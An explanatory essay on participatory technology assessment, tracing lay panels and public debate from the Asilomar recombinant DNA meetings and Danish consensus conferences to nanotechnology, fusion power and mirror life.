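# Public debate before commercialisation: participatory technology assessment from early genetic engineering to nanotechnology

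## What participatory technology assessment is and where it came from

Participatory technology assessment involves people who are neither experts nor lobbyists in judging a technology, preferably while it is still being researched. It responds to the fact that voters, consumers and legislators mostly encounter a technology only once somebody is selling it. By then, researchers, funding agencies and companies have settled much of its direction by choosing which work to fund and what the designs are for. Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon observe in *The Future of Technology Assessment* (2005) that the US Congress often addresses a technology only after it has become established.

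*Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010), which proposes a new US assessment body, uses the American car as its example. Cars brought mobility and vast industries, as their makers intended, but also sprawl, air pollution and tens of thousands of road deaths a year. No institution had the job of studying the system while the country was building it. It is hard to know whether a study in the 1940s would have foreseen all these effects. Sclove thinks many of them were foreseeable, and points to the critic Lewis Mumford, who wrote about such effects at the time, and to western Europe, which ended up with a more even mix of cars, public transport and bicycles.

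Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, done to inform decisions about it. In the participatory form, lay citizens, and sometimes groups the technology will affect, form and state their own judgments after deliberation, a discussion in which they weigh evidence and reasons together. The most important period is the exploratory stage, when a field is mostly research, with few products and few settled rules.

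### Polls, lessons, votes and consultations

Participatory technology assessment resembles several more familiar practices. An opinion poll usually records the views of people who haven't read about or discussed the subject, so their answers about a technology that few have heard of may not mean much. Science education aims to increase the public's knowledge. Members of a lay panel also learn a good deal, but the organisers want a verdict from them, and the experts who taught them may dislike it. A referendum puts a question to the whole electorate, often with binding force, whereas participatory assessments are normally advisory and often small, with about 15 members on a typical Danish panel.

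Participatory technology assessment most closely resembles stakeholder consultation, which gathers the views of organised parties with an interest in the outcome, such as companies, unions, environmental groups and consumer bodies. Consulting all of them may still leave something out. Window screens, private cars, suburban streets without sidewalks and home air conditioning all helped to reduce casual contact between American neighbours. Sclove imagines an official study of these technologies, conducted before they were adopted, with every relevant organisation on its advisory committee. The consumer group would ask about cost and safety, the union about jobs, and the environmentalists about air pollution. Probably nobody would ask whether neighbours would stop talking to each other, because no organisation exists to defend contact between neighbours. This hypothetical example doesn't show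 that a panel of laypeople would have thought of the question either, but an interest that many people share weakly does tend to have no representative. The Danish organisers' rules kept stakeholders separate from laypeople. Stakeholders could sit on the steering committee or testify as experts, but could never join the lay panel.

### An office without laypeople

The first national institution for technology assessment, the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, had no lay participants. The chair of the House science committee later traced the idea to hearings that a subcommittee began in the mid-1960s. Congress created the office in 1972 to supply, in the words of the act, "unbiased information concerning the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects" of technologies. Staff analysts wrote the reports, with advice and review from panels of outside experts and stakeholders.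 A typical study took two years and cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million, by Sclove's figures. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and other assessments.

The office's founders had also wanted it to give legislators early warning of new developments. Rodemeyer and colleagues describe how it largely gave this up under criticism from Congress. Some members saw little practical use in long-range studies, and many conservatives distrusted forecasts as a first step towards regulation. The office's work gradually shifted towards current legislative business and away from technologies at the exploratory stage.

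Former staff of the office have said that it was already participatory because stakeholders sat on its panels. Sclove responds with a classification by European practitioners, which distinguishes "classical" assessment, done only by experts, from an expert and stakeholder form, in which interested parties join the analysis, and a public form, in which citizens have the central role. Under this classification, the American office practised an extended version of the classical type, because its stakeholders advised and reviewed but did not take part in the analysis itself. Sclove also finds its reports strong on feasibility, cost and safety but weak on ethical and social effects. Sclove writes as an advocate, having initiated the first American lay panel on the Danish model in 1997, but nobody seems to dispute that the office never developed a way of hearing ordinary citizens.

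The office closed on 29 September 1995, after a new Republican majority left it out of the budget. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007) put its final-year staff at about 200 and its budget at roughly $22 million. Attempts to revive it have failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of its work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In 2019 it opened a dedicated technology assessment office. That office still has no statute of its own. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that still needs sponsors, would make it permanent.

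### Denmark turns to lay panels

A dozen European countries and the European Parliament set up assessment offices, partly on the American example. Denmark's became the best known because it consulted laypeople. The Danish Parliament, the Folketing, established the Danish Board of Technology as a temporary body in 1986, amid public argument over biotechnology and computing. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, trace its method to a much older strand of Danish politics, which they associate with the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig. In this tradition, ordinary people are seen as knowing how to live together in a community, while experts are seen as loyal to their speciality. From the late 1960s, left-wing critics of science took up the idea and argued that only laypeople could judge a technology from the standpoint of the whole society.

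In 1987 the Board held its first consensus conference, in which a lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint report. The subject was gene technology in industry and agriculture, which Marris and Joly note was still at an early stage. A 1995 law made the Board permanent and let it choose its own methods, with emphasis on those that directly involve individual members of the population, according to the text in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, counts more than 20 Danish consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. Organisers in at least 16 other countries borrowed the format. Britain's first, in 1994, dealt with plant biotechnology. Its 16 panel members included a road sweeper and an airline pilot, according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

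The Board's position in Denmark was weaker than its reputation abroad suggested. In 2002 a new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" in public life, and the list of committees to abolish at first included the Board. It survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin were writing, it had not held a consensus conference since 2005 and had no plans for another.

On 15 November 2011 all the Danish parties in the Folketing agreed to end the Board's annual grant, then 10.5 million kroner. The saving covered only about three per cent of a 300 million kroner increase in the national research reserve. Three days later the heads of the other European offices protested in an open letter, EPTA (2011), that Denmark had a leading role in the field. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the parliamentary committee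 that recommended repealing the law on the Board praised its independence and welcomed its survival in private hands.

Since June 2012 the Board has been a non-profit foundation that relies on outside project funding. A 2013 entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* links the change to a decade of politics divided into left and right blocs, in which parliamentarians had less use for independent assessments. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. The American office and the Danish Board worked very differently, but both lost their funding from the legislatures they served.

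The most convenient count of such institutions is the membership of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). EPTA's *Members* lists 14 full members and 10 associates, 24 in all, although its home page gave the total as 23 in November 2026. Full members are European bodies that work for a parliament and have their own budget and secretariat. The associates include Denmark, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Chile. These offices cover technology assessment in general, and much of their work is expert analysis, so the number that regularly convene lay panels must be smaller.

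### Why ask the public at all

Advocates give three reasons, and the evidence behind them is of quite different kinds.

One argument for participatory technology assessment is that people have a right to a say. Sclove argues that because citizens pay for new technologies through taxes and purchases and live with the results, they are owed participation or effective representation in the decisions. Citizens already elect representatives, but Sclove responds that only a handful of legislators have time to follow an emerging technology, and that they cannot know what their constituents would think about things that do not yet exist. This is a fair description of the gap, but it does not show that 15 volunteers can fill it on behalf of everyone else.

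Participation may also improve decisions. In the 1970s a Canadian inquiry under the judge Thomas Berger studied a proposed gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. Besides formal expert testimony, it took evidence from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents in 35 remote settlements. The final report drew on Inuit hunters' knowledge of the Beaufort Sea to describe the sea's vulnerability and technical matters such as how ice scours the seabed. The report influenced the government's decision to reject the original route. This is strong evidence for the value of local knowledge, but the hunters had spent their lives on that ice, and nobody has comparable experience of a technology that is still in the laboratory. At the exploratory stage, the argument for participation has to rest more on participants' values and the unexpected questions they raise.

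*Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a shorter version of Sclove's case published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives a modest example of this. In 2006, a Boston panel discussed biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies, and suggested using the data to stimulate the design of safer chemicals. A later article in a specialist journal described the idea as important and found that experts had not proposed it before.

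The reason for participation that tends to appeal most to governments is that people will accept a decision more readily if they, or people like them, had a part in it. The Danish Board subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Sclove reports that a European Commission study found in 1991 that more Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy than did citizens of other European countries. This finding fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of the debates from that of the political culture that produced them.

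These reasons usually appear together in the same document, as if one exercise could serve them all. The British debate over nanotechnology shows why that is difficult. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public debate before "deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". Horst and Irwin place this among many policy statements that expect dialogue to prevent conflict. The sociologist Brian Wynne, an early advocate of upstream engagement (debate held before large investments fix a technology's direction), objected that the report had misunderstood the idea. He saw its purpose as challenging the social assumptions that scientists and their institutions unknowingly build into research, not detecting sensitive issues early so that somebody could manage them.

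An organiser would design the British debate differently depending on who is right about its purpose. If the aim is acceptance, the organiser would ask people about likely applications, seek a statement that everyone can sign, publicise it widely and treat later calm as success. If the aim is a better decision, the panel should be free to ask what the research is for, and its report should describe the disagreements in full, since a policymaker may learn more from them than from a compromise text. Later calm would prove little, because people also go quiet when they have given up. If the public has a right to a say, who may take part and what power they have matter most. An open hearing or a vote might then be preferable to a small panel, even if the panel's discussion is better.

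### Two technologies and a timeline

Most of the cases come from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Early genetic engineering centred on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A biologist can cut a gene out of one species and insert it into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies and may produce the substance the gene codes for. Human insulin was an early product. The technique also led to genetically modified crops.

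Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. A human hair is nearly a thousand times wider than the top of that range. Materials at this scale can differ from larger pieces of the same substance in colour, strength or chemical reactivity, and these differences create both the commercial interest and the worry about safety. The word covers sunscreens and computer chips as well as much more speculative machines, so people debating "nanotechnology" have sometimes meant different things by it.

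| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Leading American biologists ask colleagues to hold off certain recombinant DNA experiments |
| 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar, California, and agree on safety conditions for resuming the work |
| 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health issues laboratory guidelines; Cambridge, Massachusetts, pauses some experiments and appoints a citizen panel |
| 1977 | The Cambridge panel reports and the city passes its own rules |
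| 1986 | Denmark sets up its Board of Technology |
| 1987 | First Danish consensus conference, on gene technology |
| 1994 | First British consensus conference, on plant biotechnology |
| 1995 | The US Office of Technology Assessment closes; the Danish Board becomes permanent |
| 2003 | Britain holds a national debate on genetically modified crops |
| 2004 | The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering call for early public debate on nanotechnology |
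| 2008 | The US National Citizens' Technology Forum brings together 74 laypeople from six states to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement |
| 2009–2010 | France holds a national public debate on nanotechnology |

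## Choosing when to hold the debate

An organiser first has to decide when to hold the debate. Early on there are few facts to discuss, but waiting for more leaves few choices open.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Collingridge dilemma has two premises and a conclusion:

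1. While a technology is new, people could change its course cheaply, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so.
2. By the time they know the harmful effects, changing course has become slow and expensive, because so much else has come to depend on the technology.
3. So good knowledge and easy control never arrive together.

The American car fits the pattern fairly well, since by the time its harms were obvious, millions of people could hardly manage without driving. But the premises describe tendencies, and some technologies stay easy to withdraw. In *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) list large scale, long lead times and entrenchment (meaning other things have developed around the technology) as features that make control harder. They thought many nanotechnologies would probably not have these features.

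Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that could be corrected later, rather than to forecast better or hold the debate earlier. He assumed that people would go on deciding in partial ignorance and would often be wrong. The mistakes in a correctable decision show up soon, do limited damage and cost little to undo. This favours, for example, building several small plants instead of one large one, and keeping a rival technology available even when the preferred one looks better.

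This works on the second premise, by keeping control easy for longer. Supporters of early public debate usually start from the first premise, but laypeople can't supply the missing facts. If toxicologists don't know what a nanoparticle does in the lung, a lay panel won't either. Early on, participants can say which results they would want or refuse, and which commitments they would not like to see made permanent. The second of these is close to what Collingridge wanted.

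### Britain moves the debate upstream

British officials became interested in early debate after the crisis over "mad cow" disease (BSE) and the fight over genetically modified crops in the 1990s. In 2000 an official inquiry into BSE and a House of Lords committee both reported a crisis of trust in the government's use of science. They partly blamed what scholars call the deficit model, the assumption that people object to a technology because they don't understand it and will stop once somebody explains it. When the government held GM Nation?, its 2003 debate on modified crops, many people at the open meetings had already made up their minds.

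The government worried that nanotechnology would go the same way, so it asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. The academies' 15-member working group included an ethicist, a social scientist, an environmentalist and a member from the National Consumer Council, as well as scientists and engineers. Over a year it took written and oral evidence, ran a survey and held two workshops with members of the public. The survey respondents who could define nanotechnology were fairly positive about it. Workshop participants, who had time to discuss the subject and question a scientist, liked the benefits but worried about long-term risks and control. When a subject is little known, the method an organiser chooses is likely to affect the opinions people express.

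The academies published their findings and 21 recommendations in July 2004. They argued that nanotechnology was still "upstream" in that funders had yet to make many of the important decisions, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and the British media had hardly noticed the field. They asked for an early, adequately funded public debate, ethics training for researchers, and a standing group to look for problems in new technologies. The government agreed to the debate in its response of early 2005, but did not use the word "upstream", which the academies had used often.

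James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for upstream engagement in *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet from the think tank Demos. For Wilsdon, truly upstream engagement meant that the public could ask "Why this technology? Why not another? Who needs it? Who owns it?", and also who would take responsibility if things went wrong. By that standard, a panel that may discuss only how to manage side effects is not upstream, however early it meets.

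### What insiders wanted from early engagement

Between August 2004 and January 2005, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people about the inquiry and its recommendations. Six came from nanoscience and its industry, five from civil society groups, and nine from science communication or the academic study of science and society. Two were members of the academies' staff, and two came from government and regulation.

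Most kinds of interviewee supported early engagement, but for different purposes. A nanoscientist on the working group thought that new technologies "need public acceptance otherwise they just won't take off". Others hoped to give people the facts before science fiction shaped their views. An American academic saw a chance to change how science and society deal with each other. A British academic thought the real subject was democratic control over the choice of technologies, and that nanotechnology was a useful occasion to discuss it.

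The doubts varied as much. One academic wondered whether early engagement might manipulate people by telling them that they'd had their say and so everything was all right. A government interviewee feared that the media would turn a dialogue into a scare. A civil society interviewee complained that much writing on dialogue assumed scientists could "carry on as normal" afterwards. This interviewee thought that real dialogue meant listening and changing as a result, and saw no sign that anybody in serious authority intended to do so.

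Several had also suspected that the inquiry itself would sideline the subject. Some changed their minds when they learned who was in the working group, and most of the early sceptics thought the published report had avoided taking too narrow a view. Pidgeon was a member of that working group, so this favourable verdict needs some caution. The article is good evidence that people wanted incompatible things from the same exercise. It is weak evidence of how common each wish was, because it doesn't report how many people held each opinion and all 24 were insiders of one sort or another.

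Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubted that one programme could both open research to public scrutiny and shape public opinion about it. They also saw a risk that officials who had once attributed objections to a deficit of understanding would now attribute them to a deficit of engagement.

### Trouble with the stream

Research, markets and rules keep changing one another, and a field as broad as nanotechnology is at several stages at once. The metaphor of a river running from the laboratory to the shop leaves this out. While the academies were describing most of nanotechnology as upstream, the clothing chain Eddie Bauer was selling stain-resistant "nanopants". In 2005 activists undressed in the window of its Chicago store, with warnings about nanotechnology painted on their bodies. Wilsdon and other advocates admitted that the image was too simple. It makes more sense to call particular decisions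 early or late than to apply those labels to a whole technology.

Participants in a very early debate may also have little to discuss. With few products or examples available, they depend on the organisers for almost everything they know about the technology, including which futures are worth considering. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon asked, for instance, whether anyone needed to spend time on the molecular machines imagined by the American writer Eric Drexler. A citizens' jury that calls its own witnesses has more freedom, but someone still has to tell the jurors what the subject is.

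The most hostile criticism comes from Lawrence, writing for the British campaign group Corporate Watch, who calls upstream engagement a confidence-building exercise for government and industry. Lawrence argues that companies learn early what worries people and adjust their marketing, while the appearance of democracy makes the public more accepting. Lawrence adds that the exercises often aren't early, since the nanotechnology business was already booming by about 2005, when they were just beginning. If they do come early, participants have to trust the experts, because there is no other source of information.

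Lawrence gives no example of a company that changed its marketing after such an exercise. A 2010 British dialogue on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) is stronger evidence. Its organisers wanted to learn how future research should be directed, conducted and communicated, which according to Lawrence left participants no real way to oppose the research itself. An organiser can check for this problem before recruiting anyone by asking the sponsor what would happen if the panel said not to go ahead.

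Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon reply that avoiding controversy need not be the aim, and that early debate could well produce more disagreement than late debate because people would be arguing about what sort of society they want. This is a fair defence of early debate in general, but it doesn't help an exercise whose sponsor is funding it to avoid controversy.

### Four activities in place of one event

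In *Real-time technology assessment*, two American scholars of science policy, Guston and Sarewitz (2002), had already proposed doing without a single well-timed event. They accepted that nobody can predict how a technology and a society will change each other, but argued that good decisions don't require it. Building codes and emergency plans, for example, reduce hurricane damage even though forecasters can't predict a particular hurricane far ahead. Guston and Sarewitz advised taking small, informed steps, observing the results and adjusting, which is very close to Collingridge's remedy. Because this works only if somebody is watching the results, they wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers from the outset, on four activities at once.

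One of these is the study of past cases. Suppose a laboratory is trying to build artificial cells that live on light. The assessors could compare them with earlier medical implants and transplants, or with genetically modified organisms, to which the public responded differently in medicine and in farming. The two comparisons lead to different expectations, so choosing the analogy is a large part of the work.

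The assessors also use publications and interviews to map who is working on what, and they repeat the mapping as the field changes. A 1995 survey of nanotechnology publications had found many kinds of researchers with little exchange between them. Debate organisers can use such a map to find the laboratories and funders that are close to making a choice.

For communication and early warning, the assessors follow media coverage and survey the public's hopes and fears. Guston and Sarewitz imagine tiny mineral crystals released into dirty air to trap pollutants in their pores. People who want cleaner air might still ask what happens when they breathe the crystals in, and researchers who hear this early can change the design. They could also change only the advertising, so Lawrence's complaint applies best to this activity.

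Laypeople take part in the remaining activity, technology assessment and choice. The assessors write a scenario of the likely effects of a laboratory's work. Scientists and laypeople then revise it together and produce alternatives. The scientists take these back to their colleagues and may choose different research questions or applications. The assessors use interviews and diaries to track whether they do. Guston and Sarewitz proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that taking part will lead researchers to favour good effects and avoid bad ones.

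They acknowledged that nanotechnology was already too large for one assessment, with more than $400 million of American federal money in the 2001 fiscal year alone, so they proposed pilot projects. They feared that the subject would be too abstract to attract the public, and suggested choosing topics that resembled existing controversies or paying people to take part. Choosing such topics would make recruitment easier, but it would probably also bring the old disputes into the assessment. They proposed funding the work from a small share of each research programme's budget, which would keep the assessors close to the laboratory but also make them dependent on the programme they were assessing.

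Continuous assessment deals well with the faults of the river metaphor, since nobody has to guess the one right moment for debate. It does less to address problems of motive, since an assessor who works inside a research programme for years may find it harder than a visiting panel to say that the programme should stop.

### Listing the decisions: fusion power

Even without settling these arguments, an organiser can list the decisions already taken about the technology, including who has funded it, what has been built, who holds the patents and which rules apply. The organiser can then estimate what it would take to reopen them, and list the decisions that are still open, who will take each one and roughly when. The debate should take place before the next large open decision, early enough for the result to reach the person deciding. If nothing that matters is open, the organiser should either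 persuade the sponsor to reopen something or call the event off. It is also worth asking a critic of the technology to draw up a second list, since sponsors may describe as settled whatever they would rather not discuss.

Fusion power is a good test case because it is part research and part industry. Fusion plants would release energy by joining light atoms, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. No commercial fusion plant exists yet. The table draws mainly on *Public perspectives on the design of fusion energy facilities* (Kawamoto, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) and *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026).

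| Kind of decision | Largely taken | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | National programmes in the US, Britain, Germany and Japan, among others; the main American one supports eight companies | Size of later funding and the conditions attached to it |
| Rules | US regulators will treat fusion differently from existing nuclear plants | Size of any emergency or exclusion zones |
| Sites | Companies have begun to assess sites, with early interest in retiring coal plants | Most locations, and how close plants may stand to homes |
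| Patents and ownership | More than 45 companies are developing their own systems | What developers must disclose, and who will own the plants |
| Plant design | Companies' choices of basic device | Waste, handling of radioactive tritium fuel, land and water use, public access |

A national panel on whether to develop fusion at all would come rather late by this list, though a parliament could still withdraw the money. A panel on how much tritium a plant may hold, or how close to houses it may be built, would be early. The patents row is the hardest for outsiders to fill in. When Verma and colleagues built a virtual-reality model of a fusion plant, ITER, a large international experiment, was the only design for which they could reliably find internal and external details. Citizens who want to discuss a company's design may first have to get the company to disclose it.

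Researchers have already held some early discussions, including four focus groups in Wisconsin in 2023. Each lasted six to eight hours, and residents discussed other energy sources before fusion. Participants wanted information like that in the table above. They wanted to know about safety, cost and realistic dates, and were strongly interested in who was making the key decisions.

In December of that year, 22 residents of southeast Michigan and 34 engineering students spent five hours in ten teams designing imaginary fusion plants. Ideas about environmental protection and safety, economic benefit and community involvement won the most votes. One team wanted to reuse Detroit's abandoned industrial buildings, and another gave its plant transparent walls so that neighbours could see in. Kawamoto and colleagues think it helped that no finished design existed, because people tend to fixate on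 a design once they have seen it. This partly answers the worry that early debates have nothing to discuss, though less well for the machine itself than for the buildings and grounds. One team found it hard to come up with ideas for the machine. Thirteen of the 22 residents had a graduate or professional degree, so they were not a typical group.

The timing suited questions about plant design, but the plants were hypothetical, and the researchers could only hope developers would use the ideas later. Verma and colleagues, some of whom ran the workshop, admit that they designed their projects themselves and that developers are seldom asked to state their own values. They want many kinds of engagement over a long period, because a single late consultation becomes a referendum on a finished project. Their six projects include focus groups, an online forum and a sound installation made from laboratory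 noises. The aims are mixed here too. Kawamoto and colleagues say they don't want to use participation to build acceptance, yet they recommend it as a route to "social license", and Verma and colleagues hope the sound installation will lead to "higher adoption and curiosity".

### Mirror life, before there is any

Fusion developers can at least alter the next plant if the first one disappoints, but developers of mirror life may not get that chance. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers warned that mirror bacteria could evade many immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation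 of "mirror life"*, 2024).

Nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND on 17 November 2026, puts the possibility 10 to 30 years away and describes policy discussion as only emerging. Scientists who signed the 2024 warning do not think anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But some simpler mirror molecules are already in clinical trials as drugs.

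The advice to take small steps and correct mistakes fails when the step is making a mirror bacterium, because nobody could recall one that escaped and spread. The debate therefore has to come before anyone makes one, when there is the least evidence. It can still consider specific intermediate achievements between the drug molecules and a living cell, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. Funders and regulators could decide about each of them separately.

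The discussion so far has involved mostly professionals. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, as the Institut Pasteur reported. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In October 2025 a workshop in Washington, DC, drew about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff, two-thirds of them online. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, give the results of its live polls:

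| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | Don't know 36%; moderately 27%; very 18%; extremely 16%; slightly 3% |
| Should research aimed at creating mirror organisms be prohibited now? | Unsure 42%; no 31%; yes 27% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | Yes 80%; unsure 14%; no 6% |

These answers are more divided than some public statements suggest. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the claim in its title. Gillum and colleagues list opposition to creating self-replicating mirror organisms as a point of consensus, although only 27% had voted for a ban. People can oppose both the work and an immediate ban without contradicting themselves. Even so, anyone preparing a briefing for laypeople should include the poll as well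 as the consensus.

Signatories of the 2024 warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which helped to pay for the Washington workshop. The fund also asked the National Academies in the United States to hold a workshop on mirror biology, and wrote the press release on the Paris conference. The conclusions may well be right, but the people who raised the alarm are also arranging much of the discussion.

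Participants in Washington wanted the public involved repeatedly, through assessments that take weeks instead of years. They also proposed "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which work would pause for review. Britain could hold such a debate through Sciencewise, its government-funded public dialogue programme, which has been running since 2004. But in April 2026, *Public dialogue*, from the country's main bioscience funder, BBSRC, listed dialogues on synthetic biology, genome editing in farmed animals and ultra-processed foods, and none on mirror life. An organiser could time debates to the evidence gates. A lay panel that met before a funder decided whether to support a mirror ribosome would have a real decision to consider, perhaps many years before a mirror organism existed.

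## Choosing the question: genetic engineering as a matter of safety

Even when a debate is held early, someone has to choose what it is about. This choice, called framing, also determines which answers count as relevant. American biologists first argued about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, when nobody had a product to sell and only a few laboratories could do the work. The timing was nearly ideal, but they limited the debate almost entirely to safety. How they did so is unusually easy to trace because the organisers taped the main meeting and several participants later gave long interviews.

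### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Many people already had antibodies to SV40 because some batches of polio vaccine, grown in monkey kidney cells, had contained it. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria would copy the virus's genes for study.

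Mertz described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but some colleagues he consulted were also uneasy, and that autumn he postponed putting the virus's DNA into bacteria. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such research, recounts Berg's decision in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

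Mertz had a different worry, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes using an interview she gave in 1977. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a class with the biologist Ethan Signer, who discussed medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. She started the virus project partly because it might help cancer research, but she largely agreed that scientists shouldn't be developing genetic engineering. She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. Pollack's call raised a danger she hadn't seriously considered, and she gave up the project.

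From the first summer, the experiment raised two questions, whether it could make people ill and whether people wanted what it would lead to. Berg pursued the first, which was Pollack's. In January 1973 he brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss whether laboratory viruses caused human cancer, and they found no evidence of a single case. A participant from Yale said that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. The two men disagreed about who may put whom at risk, and experiments on viruses could not settle that.

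### From a letter to a show of hands

By mid-1973 Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had a simple way to join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy them. When Boyer described it at a conference that June, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

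In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

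That meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final guest list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* gives a total of 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Fredrickson lists 16 journalists, the more usual figure. Apart from the press and a few lawyers, nearly everyone was a scientist. The journalists had to promise to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

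The scientists had very little evidence, and getting more meant running the experiments they suspected were dangerous. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Several participants worked late that night and had a design for a safer carrier by morning.

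On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if something went wrong. One of them, Alexander Capron, later told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that less well-informed outsiders would step in if the scientists weren't careful. Another explained the law of negligence and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to leave with an agreement. The organisers stayed up drafting one, and the next morning the participants argued over it until lunch. Berg then asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson and Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen.

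### Rules for the laboratory

The agreement let most work resume, with stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. Containment meant physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as Brenner's weakened bacteria. The table simplifies the scheme in an annotated draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
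|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest available bacteria | Staff-only access, no drawing up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered drains, lower air pressure inside than out, weakened bacteria |
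| High | Modified organisms that could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, very large-scale work with harmful products | No existing containment good enough |

The organisers wrote that protection should be greater at the beginning and change as estimates of the risks changed. Collingridge would recommend much the same kind of correctable decision five years later. NIH's new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

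NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976, grading physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. At a public hearing beforehand, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that people might think the scientists writing the rules had an interest in them, and suggested consulting a wider range of groups. Others wanted more public representation, or objected that the rules would not cover research without government funding. Yi finds that NIH nevertheless published guidelines along the lines its scientific experts had recommended.

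By then the argument had spread well beyond the profession, most famously to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council held its own hearings. In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills to regulate recombinant DNA work, including work by private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the work. Many biologists opposed legislation, and Cohen was prominent among them. None of the bills became law.

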